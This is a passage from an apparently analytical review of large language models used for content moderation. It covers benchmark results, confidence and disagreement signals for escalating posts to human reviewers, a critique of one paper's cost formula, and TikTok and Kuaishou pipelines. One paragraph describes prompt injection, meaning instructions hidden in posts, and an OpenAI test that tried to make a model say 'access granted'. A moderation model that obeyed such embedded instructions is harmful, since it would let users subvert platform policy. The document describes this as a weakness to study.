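| Professional reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

Human review cost about 65 cents per video, and Flash-Lite cost just under 2 cents. Judging by the scores, Flash-Lite made roughly 160 mistakes and the reviewers about 40, so human review cost about $8 for each mistake it avoided. Under the basic rule, reviewing every video by hand would be worth the money only if an average mistake cost more than $8. The Gemini models caught about as many risky videos as the reviewers did, and most of their mistakes were false alarms. This favours using a Gemini model as a filter and having people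 check what it flags. GPT-4o would be a poor filter for violent content, because it found only 64% of the videos about death, injury or conflict.

Adding images helped some models much more than others. Gemini 2.0 Flash's overall score rose from 0.86 with text alone to 0.91 with all inputs, and its score on death, injury and conflict rose from 0.79 to 0.91. GPT-4o scored 0.87 overall either way. Images accounted for $381 of GPT-4o's $419 cost, so it could have reached the same overall score for about $38 without them. Text alone did so well partly because the risk appeared in more than one form in 89% of the risky videos, such as in both the speech and the images.

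Many of the errors came from single words. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama put a video titled "grass dealer", about a lawn care company, in the drugs category. Every model also put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction in that category, and the Gemini models classed adult content about sex toys as children's content. Every model correctly recognised that a clip of the fictional serial killer Dexter was about death and injury, but the human reviewer did not.

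Levi and colleagues tested models that are now old, so the gap of 0.07 is weak evidence about current ones. Zefr has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells services that combine machine learning with human review. The human score is the least certain number in the table. It comes from a senior colleague who checked a sample of the reviewers' answers, and a person who checks an existing answer is likely to agree with it more often than someone who labels the video without seeing that answer. The reviewers' labels served as the answer key for the models, so if a reviewer was wrong and nobody checked that video, a model that got it right was marked wrong.

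### Random posts from Bluesky

Zefr's videos were about evenly split between risky and safe, which is nothing like the traffic on a real platform. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, built a benchmark called ModerationBench that includes a more realistic sample. It has 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, all with text and images, in four groups of 1,000:

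- random posts, of which 2.7% were unsafe;
- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, of which 84% were unsafe;
- unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, of which 35% were unsafe;
- posts from verified organisations, none of which were unsafe.

Two of the researchers judged each post separately under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements.

On the random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60, against 0.22 for the system Bluesky uses. Gemma 4, which anyone can download, scored 0.52, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.41. Bluesky's system made no false alarms but caught only 12% of the unsafe posts. Gemini 3.5 caught 67%, and 55% of its flags were correct. In 1,000 random posts with 27 unsafe ones, that means catching about 18, missing nine and wrongly flagging about 15. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a platform that removed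 posts automatically might reasonably care more about precision and prefer Bluesky's cautious settings. With only 27 unsafe posts, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3.5's recall is wide, from about 48% to 81%.

Majumdar and colleagues also compared two ways of guiding the models. One was to give them increasingly detailed instructions: the definition of each label, the reasons behind the policy, and specific rules with their exceptions. Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged, mostly by preventing false alarms, and raised F1 by up to 25%. The other was to give them ten past examples of each label and ten safe posts. Typical examples worked best, and with them Gemini 3.5 scored 0.59, almost the same as with instructions. But the many images in the examples made Gemma 4 more than six times slower and roughly tripled the cost of Gemini 3.5.

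Choosing the examples most similar to the post under review made the results worse, because the models started flagging too many posts. This was probably because a harmless post then appeared beside dozens of similar violations and only ten safe posts, which didn't resemble it. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, had more success on a text version of the same benchmark. They retrieved the five most similar posts, safe or unsafe, and F1 for a model called Jev rose from 0.73 to 0.79. A platform that uses precedents should therefore keep examples of what it allows as well as what it removes.

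General models did better than models built for safety. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to screen chatbot conversations, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, while the general model it derives from scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the Bluesky policy raised its score only to 0.24, so training on one fixed set of categories seems to make a model harder to adapt to a different policy.

### Why 0.60 and 0.91 are not comparable

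F1, like precision, falls when violations are rarer, so scores from different test sets aren't directly comparable. Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 on random Bluesky posts, where a system that flagged everything would score 0.05. An older Gemini model scored 0.91 on Zefr's videos, where flagging everything would score 0.71. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, the four leading models all scored 0.92, barely better than the 0.91 for flagging everything.

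The table below shows roughly what would happen if each test had the other's share of violations and each model's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same.

| Model and test | Share of violations | F1 in the test | F1 with the other test's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on Zefr's videos | 55% | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 on random Bluesky posts | 2.7% | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The older model's precision drops to 0.23 because it wrongly flags about 17% of safe videos, compared with about 1.5% for the newer one. This comparison is still rough, because the two tests use different policies and the safe videos in Zefr's sample were probably harder to judge than ordinary posts. A platform deciding how many reviewers it needs can get a usable precision figure only from a random sample of its own traffic.

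### Community rules and newer models

Results are much weaker when the rules belong to a small community. PluRule, a benchmark of Reddit comments, pairs each comment that broke a community rule with one from the same discussion that did not. The model has to name the broken rule or answer "none", so always answering "none" scores 50%. According to figures cited by Mazzoni and Failla, GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% when given only the comment and 57.7% with the most helpful surrounding context. Given only the comment, it named the right rule for 41% of violations and wrongly flagged 31% of acceptable comments.

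Mazzoni and Failla tested two models that return a choice or a probability instead of free text. Jev, the better of the two, scored 48.4% on PluRule when it had the full list of rules and 53.6% when it also had five similar past decisions. On a test of Facebook's 41-part hate speech policy, past decisions raised its score from 29.4% to 51.6%. With those decisions, Jev detected 96.5% of the violations in the Facebook test but identified the correct part of the policy for only 54.3%. A platform that has to tell users which rule they broke needs a model that can do both.

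Newer general models do not remove the need for a specialised component. Lu and colleagues tried GPT-6.1-sol as the part of CaseLaw that picks out suspicious passages, running it five times on each post. For about 12% of safe posts, the five most similar past cases varied between runs. Xiaohongshu's own trained model gave the same cases each time and led to more accurate final decisions. Two users who post the same thing may therefore get different decisions from a general model, even if its average accuracy is high.

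### Results by language

Zefr's models did worse on videos that weren't in English, but the study doesn't give separate scores for each language. *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) tested models on Urdu, which has about 246 million speakers. Five models classified about 4,500 posts as hateful, offensive or normal, first in the original Urdu and then in their own English translations. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its label for 15.9% of posts, and Qwen 2.5, a small open model, changed its label for 31.6%. The share of all posts that a model labelled normal in Urdu but harmful in English ranged from 2.4% (GPT-4o) to 9.9% (Qwen).

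When a label changes after translation, the change doesn't show which label was right, and a translation can make a post sound harsher or milder. When the researchers repeated the test on 125 posts with Google Translate, three of the models changed between 12% and 15% of their labels, close to the results with their own translations. With a weaker translation system, 19% to 25% of labels changed. Urdu in Latin letters gave more consistent results than Urdu in its usual script, but each kind of Latin-script text came from only one dataset.

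The problem is wider than Urdu. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites AfriHate, a collection of posts in 15 African languages labeled by native speakers. Models' performance on it depended heavily on the language. The AfriHate paper also notes two opposite failures in the Global South, where some harmful posts went unmoderated and some harmless ones were removed because they contained a keyword. An average over all languages can hide both failures. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but only on exam questions in a chat, which doesn't show how well it applies a policy in any of them.

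### Reclaimed slurs

The same word can be abusive or affectionate depending on who says it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general models, four moderation models and Perspective API on 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs (the n-word, the f-word and the b-word). For each post, at least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the slur was derogatory or reclaimed (used, for example, to express pride or friendship).

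The systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where nearly every score was below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, a model for screening chatbot requests, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

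The definitions raised the F1 of four systems and lowered that of two. Google's ShieldGemma improved most, from 0.45 to 0.64, but it did so by becoming more lenient about derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, so it missed more abuse. The models also started repeating the wording of the definitions in their explanations, whichever answer they gave. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions can't supply the judgement these posts need, and suggest sending such categories to human reviewers.

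That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the experiment shows. The community members assumed that the author belonged to the group, but the prompt without definitions didn't mention this, so some of the disagreement may come from missing information rather than poor judgement. The models were also old (including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2), and WildGuard wasn't designed for this task. Still, a human reviewer who sees only the post lacks the same context. Escalation will help only if the reviewer can see the author's account and the conversation, or knows the community.

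### Whether written rules are enough

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, object to the practice of moderating by prompt, partly on technical grounds. A platform that uses a general model adds its rules to a set of instructions in which the model developer's take priority, so a rule that looks firm is only one instruction among several. Prompts also steer models unreliably, and users can write posts that contain instructions to the model.

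Neumann and colleagues want models only to assist or supplement human decisions, partly because moderation is part of how communities govern themselves. When moderators argue over a difficult case, they also work out what the rule should mean. If a model applies the rules instead, volunteers lose this experience, and a community may start to write rules that suit the model. A model also can't take responsibility for a decision.

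The best reply to the technical objection is that a prompt only has to be better than the available alternatives. On Bluesky posts, detailed written rules made models much more accurate, and the best models found far more violations than the existing system. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) found similar gains from fuller policies, even when a language model had drafted them from web searches. In several areas of advertising, these drafts gave much of the benefit of an expert's text. A platform can also run an open model itself, which gives it control over the full set of instructions. Instructions hidden in posts remain a weakness. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user's message was meant to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one only 51%. The test used a chat setting, but anyone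 could try the same attack in a post.

Better accuracy doesn't answer the objection about deliberation, but it doesn't follow that a person must take part in every decision. Platforms already block known abuse images by matching hashes, and the company is responsible for the result even though the software can't be. People could keep debating a sample of cases and revising the policy while a model decides the other cases. The objection is most convincing for contested posts, because deciding one often settles what the rule means.

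### Live traffic, new policies and disputed answers

A fixed test set can't show how a model handles live traffic. ModerationBench leaves out video, conversation threads and the pages that posts link to, and it did not test the models on a live stream. People in a fixed set also don't react to the model, whereas users whose posts are removed soon try new spellings. Costs also rise with scale. Running Gemini 3.5 on the 4,000 Bluesky posts with the full policy cost about $49, or just over a cent per post. At that rate, the hypothetical platform with 10 million posts a day would spend more than $120,000 a day.

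Policies also change after testing. Lu and colleagues simulated such a change with 50,000 Xiaohongshu posts about hostility between men and women, which 20 expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. A revised policy with new exceptions changed the correct label for 10,000 of the posts. CaseLaw's average precision fell from 84.6% to 82.9%, while that of a model fine-tuned on the original policy fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. The average precision of a model given the policy as text, without examples, fell from about 50% to 46%.

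CaseLaw adapted without retraining, but only because experts had supplied the new labels. If the affected posts were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases in its library needed new labels. The method therefore moves work from engineers to labellers. The test doesn't show how CaseLaw would perform in the days after a policy change, before experts had relabelled the affected cases.

The hardest problem is that some "correct" answers are disputed. Majumdar and colleagues looked at posts on which Gemma 4 and another open model, Qwen 3.5, disagreed, and two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision. Their agreement was only 0.27 on the scale where 0 is chance, compared with 0.81 when the team first labelled the posts. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the two researchers preferred the same decision only 40% of the time.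 A model can therefore lose points on such posts for an answer that one of the researchers would accept.

Labels can also be wrong. In the Urdu study, the original annotators had marked 1,216 posts as hateful that all five models classified as normal. In a pilot, the researchers had found a post labeled hateful that defended a religious minority. They did not review the 1,216 posts by hand, so some may be abuse that every model missed and others may be annotators' mistakes.

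## Offline tests: which signals pick the cases people should see

Several signals can indicate how likely a model is to be wrong about a post. Researchers compare them by checking which best picks out the model's errors. Some recent studies instead check which signals pick out the posts that people disagree about, and the best signal for one purpose can be useless for the other.

### Signals from a single answer

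A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If the model has to answer yes or no, the simplest signal is the probability of the answer it chose. The margin is the gap between the two most likely answers. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the answers:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Entropy is zero if one answer has all the probability and one bit if two answers have 50% each.

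All three signals rank posts in the same order when there are only two possible answers, so it hardly matters which one a platform uses. With more answers they can differ. Suppose a model chooses among four policy categories. For one post it gives two categories 50% each, and for another it gives the four categories 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. The top probability is 50% for both posts. The first post is more uncertain by margin (0 points against 30), but the second is more uncertain by entropy (1.76 bits against 1).

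A platform can also prompt the model to rate its own confidence. This works even with commercial services that hide token probabilities, but the ratings are coarse. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found that the open model Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values on a whole sentiment test, and gave 95% for more than half of its answers. A threshold can only fall between these values. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. Getting above 98% required the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7%. On a platform with a million posts a day, moving to that threshold would send reviewers another 161,000 posts a day.

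To fix this, Merdjanovska and colleagues propose using the probabilities the model assigns to possible digits. A model that writes "95" may also have given some probability to 8 or 7 as the first digit, and averaging over the possible digits gives hundreds of different values. With this method, reaching 98% accuracy required rejecting only 28.1% of answers. It needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with services that hide them.

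Studies disagree on whether stated confidence or token probability is the better signal. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study that favoured stated confidence, another that favoured token probabilities for less common questions, and a third in which agreement between repeated answers beat stated confidence. It also shows that which signal performs best can depend on how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers stay the same. A platform therefore has to test the signals on its own model and policy.

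### Agreement between repeated runs

Another approach is to run the model several times with some randomness and count how often it gives the same answer. Four runs cost about four times as much as one, and agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 runs per question. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs agreed on 77% of the science questions, and the majority answer was wrong for 48% of those. GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which reached that level of agreement less often and was wrong on 36% of the questions where it did.

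Most posts are much easier than these questions, so the error rate among unanimous moderation decisions should be far lower. But moderation models can fail for the same reason. A model that has learned that a certain word is always abusive will repeat that mistake in every run. Using models from different companies may not fix this. In a smaller check, Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

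### Predicting the model's errors

No single signal is reliable everywhere, so a platform can combine several. *LLM Performance Predictors*, by Or Bachar and colleagues, mostly at Zefr, trains a small second model to predict whether the moderation model's answer is right.

The moderation model first outputs one of four codes: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 for inconclusive evidence and 3 for an inconclusive definition. If it outputs 2 or 3, the researchers run it again and force a yes or no, but keep the original code as a signal. They also use the token-probability measures described above and the model's stated confidence as signals. They tried prompting the model to reason step by step, but this raised its confidence without improving calibration, so they left it out of the results.

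The second model uses ridge regression, which predicts correctness from a weighted sum of the signals. If *z* is 1 when the answer was right and 0 when it was wrong, and *f* is the list of signals, training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

average of (*z* − *w*·*f* − *b*)² + *λ*‖*w*‖²

The last term penalises large weights. Because the signals overlap, without this penalty the method could give two nearly identical signals huge weights that cancel out. A further step converts the result into a probability that the answer is right.

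Bachar and colleagues tested nine models on Zefr's 1,500 videos and seven of them on 1,680 English texts that OpenAI had labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The models, which include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.2, are now old. The researchers compared the predictor with simple thresholds on top probability, margin and entropy.

The predictor's clearest success was with GPT-4o-mini on text. The predictor escalated 148 of about 900 answers, while the margin, the best simple signal, escalated 331. It also ranked the answers better, raising the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.93. AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The reported cost fell from $132 to $38, compared with $127 for trusting every answer.

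The video results were mixed. GPT-4o-mini's escalations fell from 107 to 80 out of about 300, and its reported cost fell from $37 to $22. With Qwen3-14B, the predictor cost the same as the best simple signal, and with Llama it cost slightly more. Even on the paper's own figures, two of the nine models cost more with the predictor ($45 and $47) than with no review ($42).

For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, using the predictor instead of the margin reduced escalations from 90 to 20, mostly because the predictor missed more errors. The F1 scores imply that it caught only 8 of the 45 errors in the test, while the margin caught about 30. The AUROC also fell, from 0.75 to 0.68. Bachar and colleagues present the drop in escalations, and in reported cost from $51 to $40, as an improvement.

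### What the escalations cost

The dollar figures have a more serious problem. The paper calculates cost as

*c*ₘ × missed errors + (*c*ᵣ − *c*ₘ) × caught errors + *c*ᵣ × unnecessary reviews

where *c*ₘ is the cost of an error and *c*ᵣ the cost of a review, which the researchers set at about 64% of *c*ₘ. The first term charges for every error that gets through. The second subtracts the cost of every error that a reviewer catches. But a caught error has already reduced the bill, because it is no longer among the missed ones. The formula therefore counts each avoided loss twice.

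In ordinary accounting, the only costs are *c*ₘ for each missed error and *c*ᵣ for each review. The paper doesn't report costs this way, but its other figures can be used to recalculate them. The January 2026 version gives 150 errors in the text test. If trusting every answer costs $127, an error costs about $0.85 and a review about $0.54. Each method's reported cost then implies how many errors it caught.

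| GPT-4o-mini on text | Escalated | Errors caught | Reported cost | Recalculated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every answer | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Margin | 331 | about 103 | $132 | about $219 |
| Error predictor | 148 | about 100 | $38 | about $123 |

The predictor is still much better than the margin, because it catches about as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. But its saving over no review at all shrinks from 70% to about 3%, and even that is uncertain. The conference version of *LLM Performance Predictors*, published in May, gives 135 errors instead of 150, which makes the predictor's cost $127, the same as trusting every answer. The F1 scores suggest a larger saving, since they imply 105 caught errors out of 150 and a cost of $118.

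In the same recalculation, none of the other six models tested on text is cheaper with the predictor than with no review, and none of the nine tested on video clearly is. GPT-4o-mini's cost on video rises from $42 with no review to about $56 with the predictor.

An appendix to the January version gives another reason for doubt. It recalculates the costs at different review prices but keeps the same escalations, so the cost should rise with the price. Instead, it falls and then rises for all seven models on text. GPT-4o-mini's costs are 78, 38 and 178 when a review costs 40%, 64% and 90% as much as an error.

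The savings disappear mainly because reviews are expensive in this example. When a review costs 64% as much as an error, escalation saves money only if more than 64% of the escalated answers are wrong, even if reviewers never make mistakes. The predictor just reaches that level for GPT-4o-mini on text, where about 100 of the 148 escalated answers were wrong. But if most of a group of yes-or-no answers are wrong, software can reverse them all. That would leave about 50 missed errors and 48 new ones, at a cost of about $83 and with no reviewers. The double counting hides this because it halves the chance of error at which a review seems worthwhile, from 64% to 32%.

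Zefr estimated the cost of an error from the customers it expected to lose, not from harm to users. If a review cost only 10% as much as an error, as it might for threats or child safety, the total cost with the same 148 escalations would equal that of 65 errors, compared with 150 with no review. The predictor could therefore be very useful for serious violations, though the published costs don't show that it is useful for ordinary ones. The benefit on live traffic is also uncertain, because the researchers removed many correct answers from the test data, leaving about one answer in six wrong. If errors are rarer in live traffic, more of the escalations will be unnecessary.

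### Missing evidence or a gap in the policy

The two "inconclusive" codes are meant to show why the model is unsure. Suppose a policy bans videos that promote alcohol. If the soundtrack is too muffled to tell whether the speaker is recommending a drink, evidence is missing. If a cook pours wine into a sauce and praises the brand, what happened is clear, but the policy may not specify whether this counts as promotion. A reviewer can decide the second video, but the same question will come up with similar videos until somebody changes the policy.

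Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using policy gaps to update the guidelines or retrain the model. The second suggestion makes sense, but the first is less convincing, because a senior reviewer with the same muffled soundtrack has no more evidence to work with. It would often take less effort for the agent to fetch a better transcript or the rest of the conversation before a person looks at the case.

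The model used these codes for fewer than 5% of cases. Removing them from the predictor raised costs, most visibly for two Gemini models, but those costs were calculated with the faulty formula. The experiments also tested only whether the codes help to predict errors, not whether models are right when they identify the policy as the problem. Whether they are right matters more if the code decides which team receives the case.

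A more direct way to find a policy gap is to rewrite the rule and see whether the disagreement goes away. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, did this with political texts. They first labelled texts from 14 published studies themselves, using the same written instructions they gave to 13 models. For one of the studies, they then wrote clearer definitions, listed what to include and exclude, and explained how to treat mixed cases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models agreed with the humans almost as closely, but two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

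The improvement may be somewhat exaggerated, since the coders had seen the texts before and belonged to the team that wrote the new rules. Still, it suggests that much of what looks like a difference of opinion can come from vague instructions. The disagreement that remained under the new rules would better measure how contested the texts were.

Nakamura and colleagues also found that the models disagreed with each other more often on texts that divided people. In the studies where people agreed fairly well overall, two models chosen at random gave different answers on about 8% of the texts where people were unanimous and 25% of those where people were split. This is compatible with Ding's results, because disagreement between models can be a useful warning even though their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

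### Confident answers to contested posts

A single model's confidence may not give this warning. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested a cheap model that, like Jev, returns a probability instead of text. The test used 142,658 online comments, each with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. Yadav counted the quarter of comments with the most even splits as contested.

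The model's confidence did not help identify the comments that raters disagreed on. Its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. For example, the model gave a 96% chance of being toxic to a comment that thanked somebody for demonstrating their "lack of a functioning brain", but only 59% of the raters agreed. A platform that sent only cases below 90% confidence to human reviewers would have removed this comment automatically, and its records would not show that about four in ten people saw no violation.

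Yadav found a better signal by adding six narrower questions to the same request: whether the comment was severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting, an attack on an identity group or sexually explicit. If the model was unsure about several of these, people were likely to disagree about the comment as a whole. The average entropy of the six answers predicted this disagreement with an AUROC of 0.75. The extra questions cost almost nothing, because the vendor charges for input and not for answers.

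The choice of questions matters. Three questions about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person scored only 0.52, even though the model often detected sarcasm in the contested comments. The six better questions came from the dataset's own categories, which may be why they worked well. On a second corpus, about hate speech instead of toxicity, those six also scored only 0.52. The questions aren't necessary for every model. On a smaller set of 435 comments, Perspective API's own confidence found contested comments better (0.75) than the spread of its answers did (0.68), though it had been trained on this corpus.

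The ranking reversed when Yadav measured expected penalties instead. A missed violation carried a penalty of 5, a false removal 1 and a review 0.5. The share of raters who called a comment toxic served as the probability of a violation. If half the raters call a comment toxic, the most evenly they can split, the expected penalty is 2.5 for leaving it up and 0.5 for removing it. A review also carries a penalty of 0.5, so escalating the comment is no better than removing it. If one rater in six calls it toxic, the expected penalty is about 0.83 for either automatic decision, and a review lowers it by 0.33. Escalation lowers the expected penalty when between 10% and 50% of raters call a comment toxic, and a majority would leave most of those comments up.

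On this measure, the model's confidence was the better signal, and the spread of its answers was hardly better than choosing comments at random. But confidence did well partly by luck. The model exaggerated toxicity so much that when it reported 50%, only about 24% of raters agreed, which happens to be close to the one-in-six point where a review reduces expected loss the most. After Yadav corrected the scores, escalating the comments nearest 50% did worse than choosing at random. A platform with corrected scores should instead calculate each post's expected loss from the better automatic decision and escalate the posts where it is highest, as the basic rule recommends. In the test, this worked as well as raw confidence, and it doesn't depend on the model exaggerating toxicity.

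A confidence threshold can therefore catch costly mistakes and still miss most contested posts, wherever the platform sets it. A platform that wants people to decide contested posts has to reserve reviewers' time for them. It also needs a reason other than the cost of errors, because in Yadav's calculation the most contested posts are not worth reviewing.

### Disagreement between roles

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, looked for contested posts by giving one model five roles, focused on preventing harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression and the law. In each role, the model classified a post as keep or remove and generated an explanation. Software then measured how similar the explanations were by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

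This gives four groups, depending on whether at least four of the five roles made the same decision and whether their reasons were similar. Wawer and Chudziak were most interested in cases where the roles gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. They argue that in these cases, the roles understood the post in the same way but disagreed about what matters more. The table shows results for 1,000 English posts from a public hate speech corpus, with human disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1.

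| Roles' reasons | Roles' decisions | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Different | 127 | 0.81 |
| Different | Different | 635 | 0.73 |

People did disagree most about the posts in the third row. The full scheme identified the most contested quarter of posts with an AUROC of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.59. Counting the roles' votes without reading their reasons gave 0.66 and 0.50, and one model's stated confidence gave 0.61 and 0.47. The results were similar with two other models. The advantage disappeared when all five copies had the same prompt, so it came from the different roles.

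People disagreed more about posts where the roles reached the same decision for similar reasons than about posts where they reached it for different reasons. This doesn't fit the theory, which says the posts with similar reasons should be the safest to automate. There were only 41 of those posts, so the result may be chance, but a platform shouldn't automate such cases based on the theory alone.

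The larger practical problem is volume, because the roles disagreed on 762 of the 1,000 posts, far too many for people to review. If a quarter of the posts count as contested, escalating all 762 would give an F1 of at most 0.49, so the reported 0.59 must depend on a narrower selection. People could review just the 127 posts in the third row, but those would include at most about half of the contested ones. The method also requires five written explanations per post, so a large platform could use it only on a small share of its traffic.

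Yadav's sub-questions scored 0.52 on the same corpus, so the roles look like the better signal for hate speech. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different samples and measures of human disagreement. Neither tested its signal with professional moderators.

Human disagreement is also an imperfect target. In one of Wawer and Chudziak's examples, a user complains that "these people" have lost touch with reality and are destroying what "we" built. The roles concerned with harm and community norms would remove the post, while those concerned with free expression and the law would keep it. Human raters were also sharply divided. The disagreement could reflect a real conflict between protecting a group and protecting political speech, but nobody in the test knew who "these people" were. If they are a football club's owners, one reviewer could settle the matter by reading the surrounding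 conversation, which would take less reviewer time than convening a panel.

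## Engineering reports: pipelines running on large platforms

Some platform companies publish engineering papers that describe their production systems and compare them with the systems they replaced. The most detailed papers come from TikTok and its owner ByteDance, the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, and Pinterest.

### Why a costly model can't read every upload

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, put TikTok's traffic at tens of billions of uploads and live streams a quarter. Even 20 billion a quarter would be about 220 million a day. According to Yang and colleagues, captioning a million videos costs $4,830 with GPT-4.1 and $3,444 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those prices, captioning every upload would cost about $1.1 million a day with GPT-4.1 or $760,000 with Gemini. ByteDance's own model, UNIVID, costs $180 per million videos, or about $40,000 a day.

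An agent that calls tools needs far more computing than a model that answers once. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a TikTok agent that can look up past examples, consult longer definitions and zoom in on part of a frame. The agent takes 10 to 30 seconds per video, and processing 200,000 videos a day requires 83.5 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. At that rate, 220 million videos a day would need about 3,800 chips running continuously. TikTok therefore runs the agent offline, mainly to label training data for the much smaller models that screen uploads. The agent's labels don't trigger enforcement by themselves.

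A cascade uses the expensive model only where the cheap one finds something suspicious. Suppose the first model costs *c*₁ per video and passes on a share *s* of the traffic to a second model that costs *c*₂. The average cost per video is

*c*₁ + *s* × *c*₂

If the first stage catches a share *r*₁ of the violations and the second catches a share *r*₂ of those it receives, the cascade catches *r*₁ × *r*₂ of them. Two stages that each catch 90% therefore catch only 81% together. The second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms but never receives the violations the first stage missed, so the first stage should pass on anything doubtful, even if most of it is harmless.

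### TikTok's router and ranker

Filter-And-Refine, the TikTok cascade that Wang and colleagues built, has two stages, a router and a ranker. The router converts each video into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compares it with the embeddings of the seed videos. Training the router requires no labels, and engineers can extend its coverage by adding seeds. Software picks some seeds by grouping similar videos, and annotators choose others by hand.

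The ranker is a version of LLaVA, an open vision-language model whose language model has about 7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained it on 300,000 examples, split equally among general questions about images, descriptions of videos and moderation decisions. Training took about 20 hours on eight A100 chips. On 50,000 videos, the ranker scored an F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for a traditional classifier, a relative gain of 66.5%. It needed only 2% as much human-labelled data as the classifier. Without this training, LLaVA scored 0.31, lower than the classifier, so a larger general model alone would not have improved the results.

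All 50,000 test videos came from the router's output, so the test measures *r*₂ but not *r*₁, and the paper doesn't estimate how many violations the router drops. The paper also puts the cost of the cascade at 1.5% of the cost of running the ranker on everything. By the formula above, it should be at least 2.5%, because the router passes on 2.5% of the traffic. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

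Wang and colleagues then ran a live A/B test on 12 kinds of violation, dividing traffic between two versions of the system. Automatic enforcement actions rose by 41.27% on average, and by between 22% and 66% for individual kinds of violation. Precision rose by 19.16%.

The number of false removals fell only if the old system's precision was above about 60%, and the paper doesn't give that figure. A 19.16% relative gain from 80% would bring precision to about 95%, so 100 actions with 20 mistakes would become 141 actions with about 7. The same gain from 50% would bring precision to about 60%, and 50 mistakes would become 57.

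### Learning from decided cases at Kuaishou

Kuaishou trains its moderation model on individual cases. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2025) compares this approach to common law, in which judges follow earlier decisions, and contrasts it with policies that resemble a legal code. The system, KuaiMod, learns from precedents during training, whereas Xiaohongshu's CaseLaw retrieves them for each new video. Written rules still matter, since the first 15 categories of violation came from Kuaishou's moderation guidelines. The list has since grown to more than 100 as annotators found cases that didn't fit.

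Viewers' reactions determine which videos become candidate cases. Three queues collect probable violations:

- videos with more than 30 reports;
- videos that more than half of the people rating them dislike;
- videos with more than 2,000 plays and over 80% negative comments.

A fourth queue supplies acceptable videos, which have passed manual review with no reports and very few dislikes. Annotators decide whether each video breaks the rules and which category applies. A 20-billion-parameter model then writes an explanation in fixed steps. It describes the video, checks the title, speech and on-screen text, and uses viewers' comments if the case is still unclear. People correct faulty explanations, and a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model is trained on the results.

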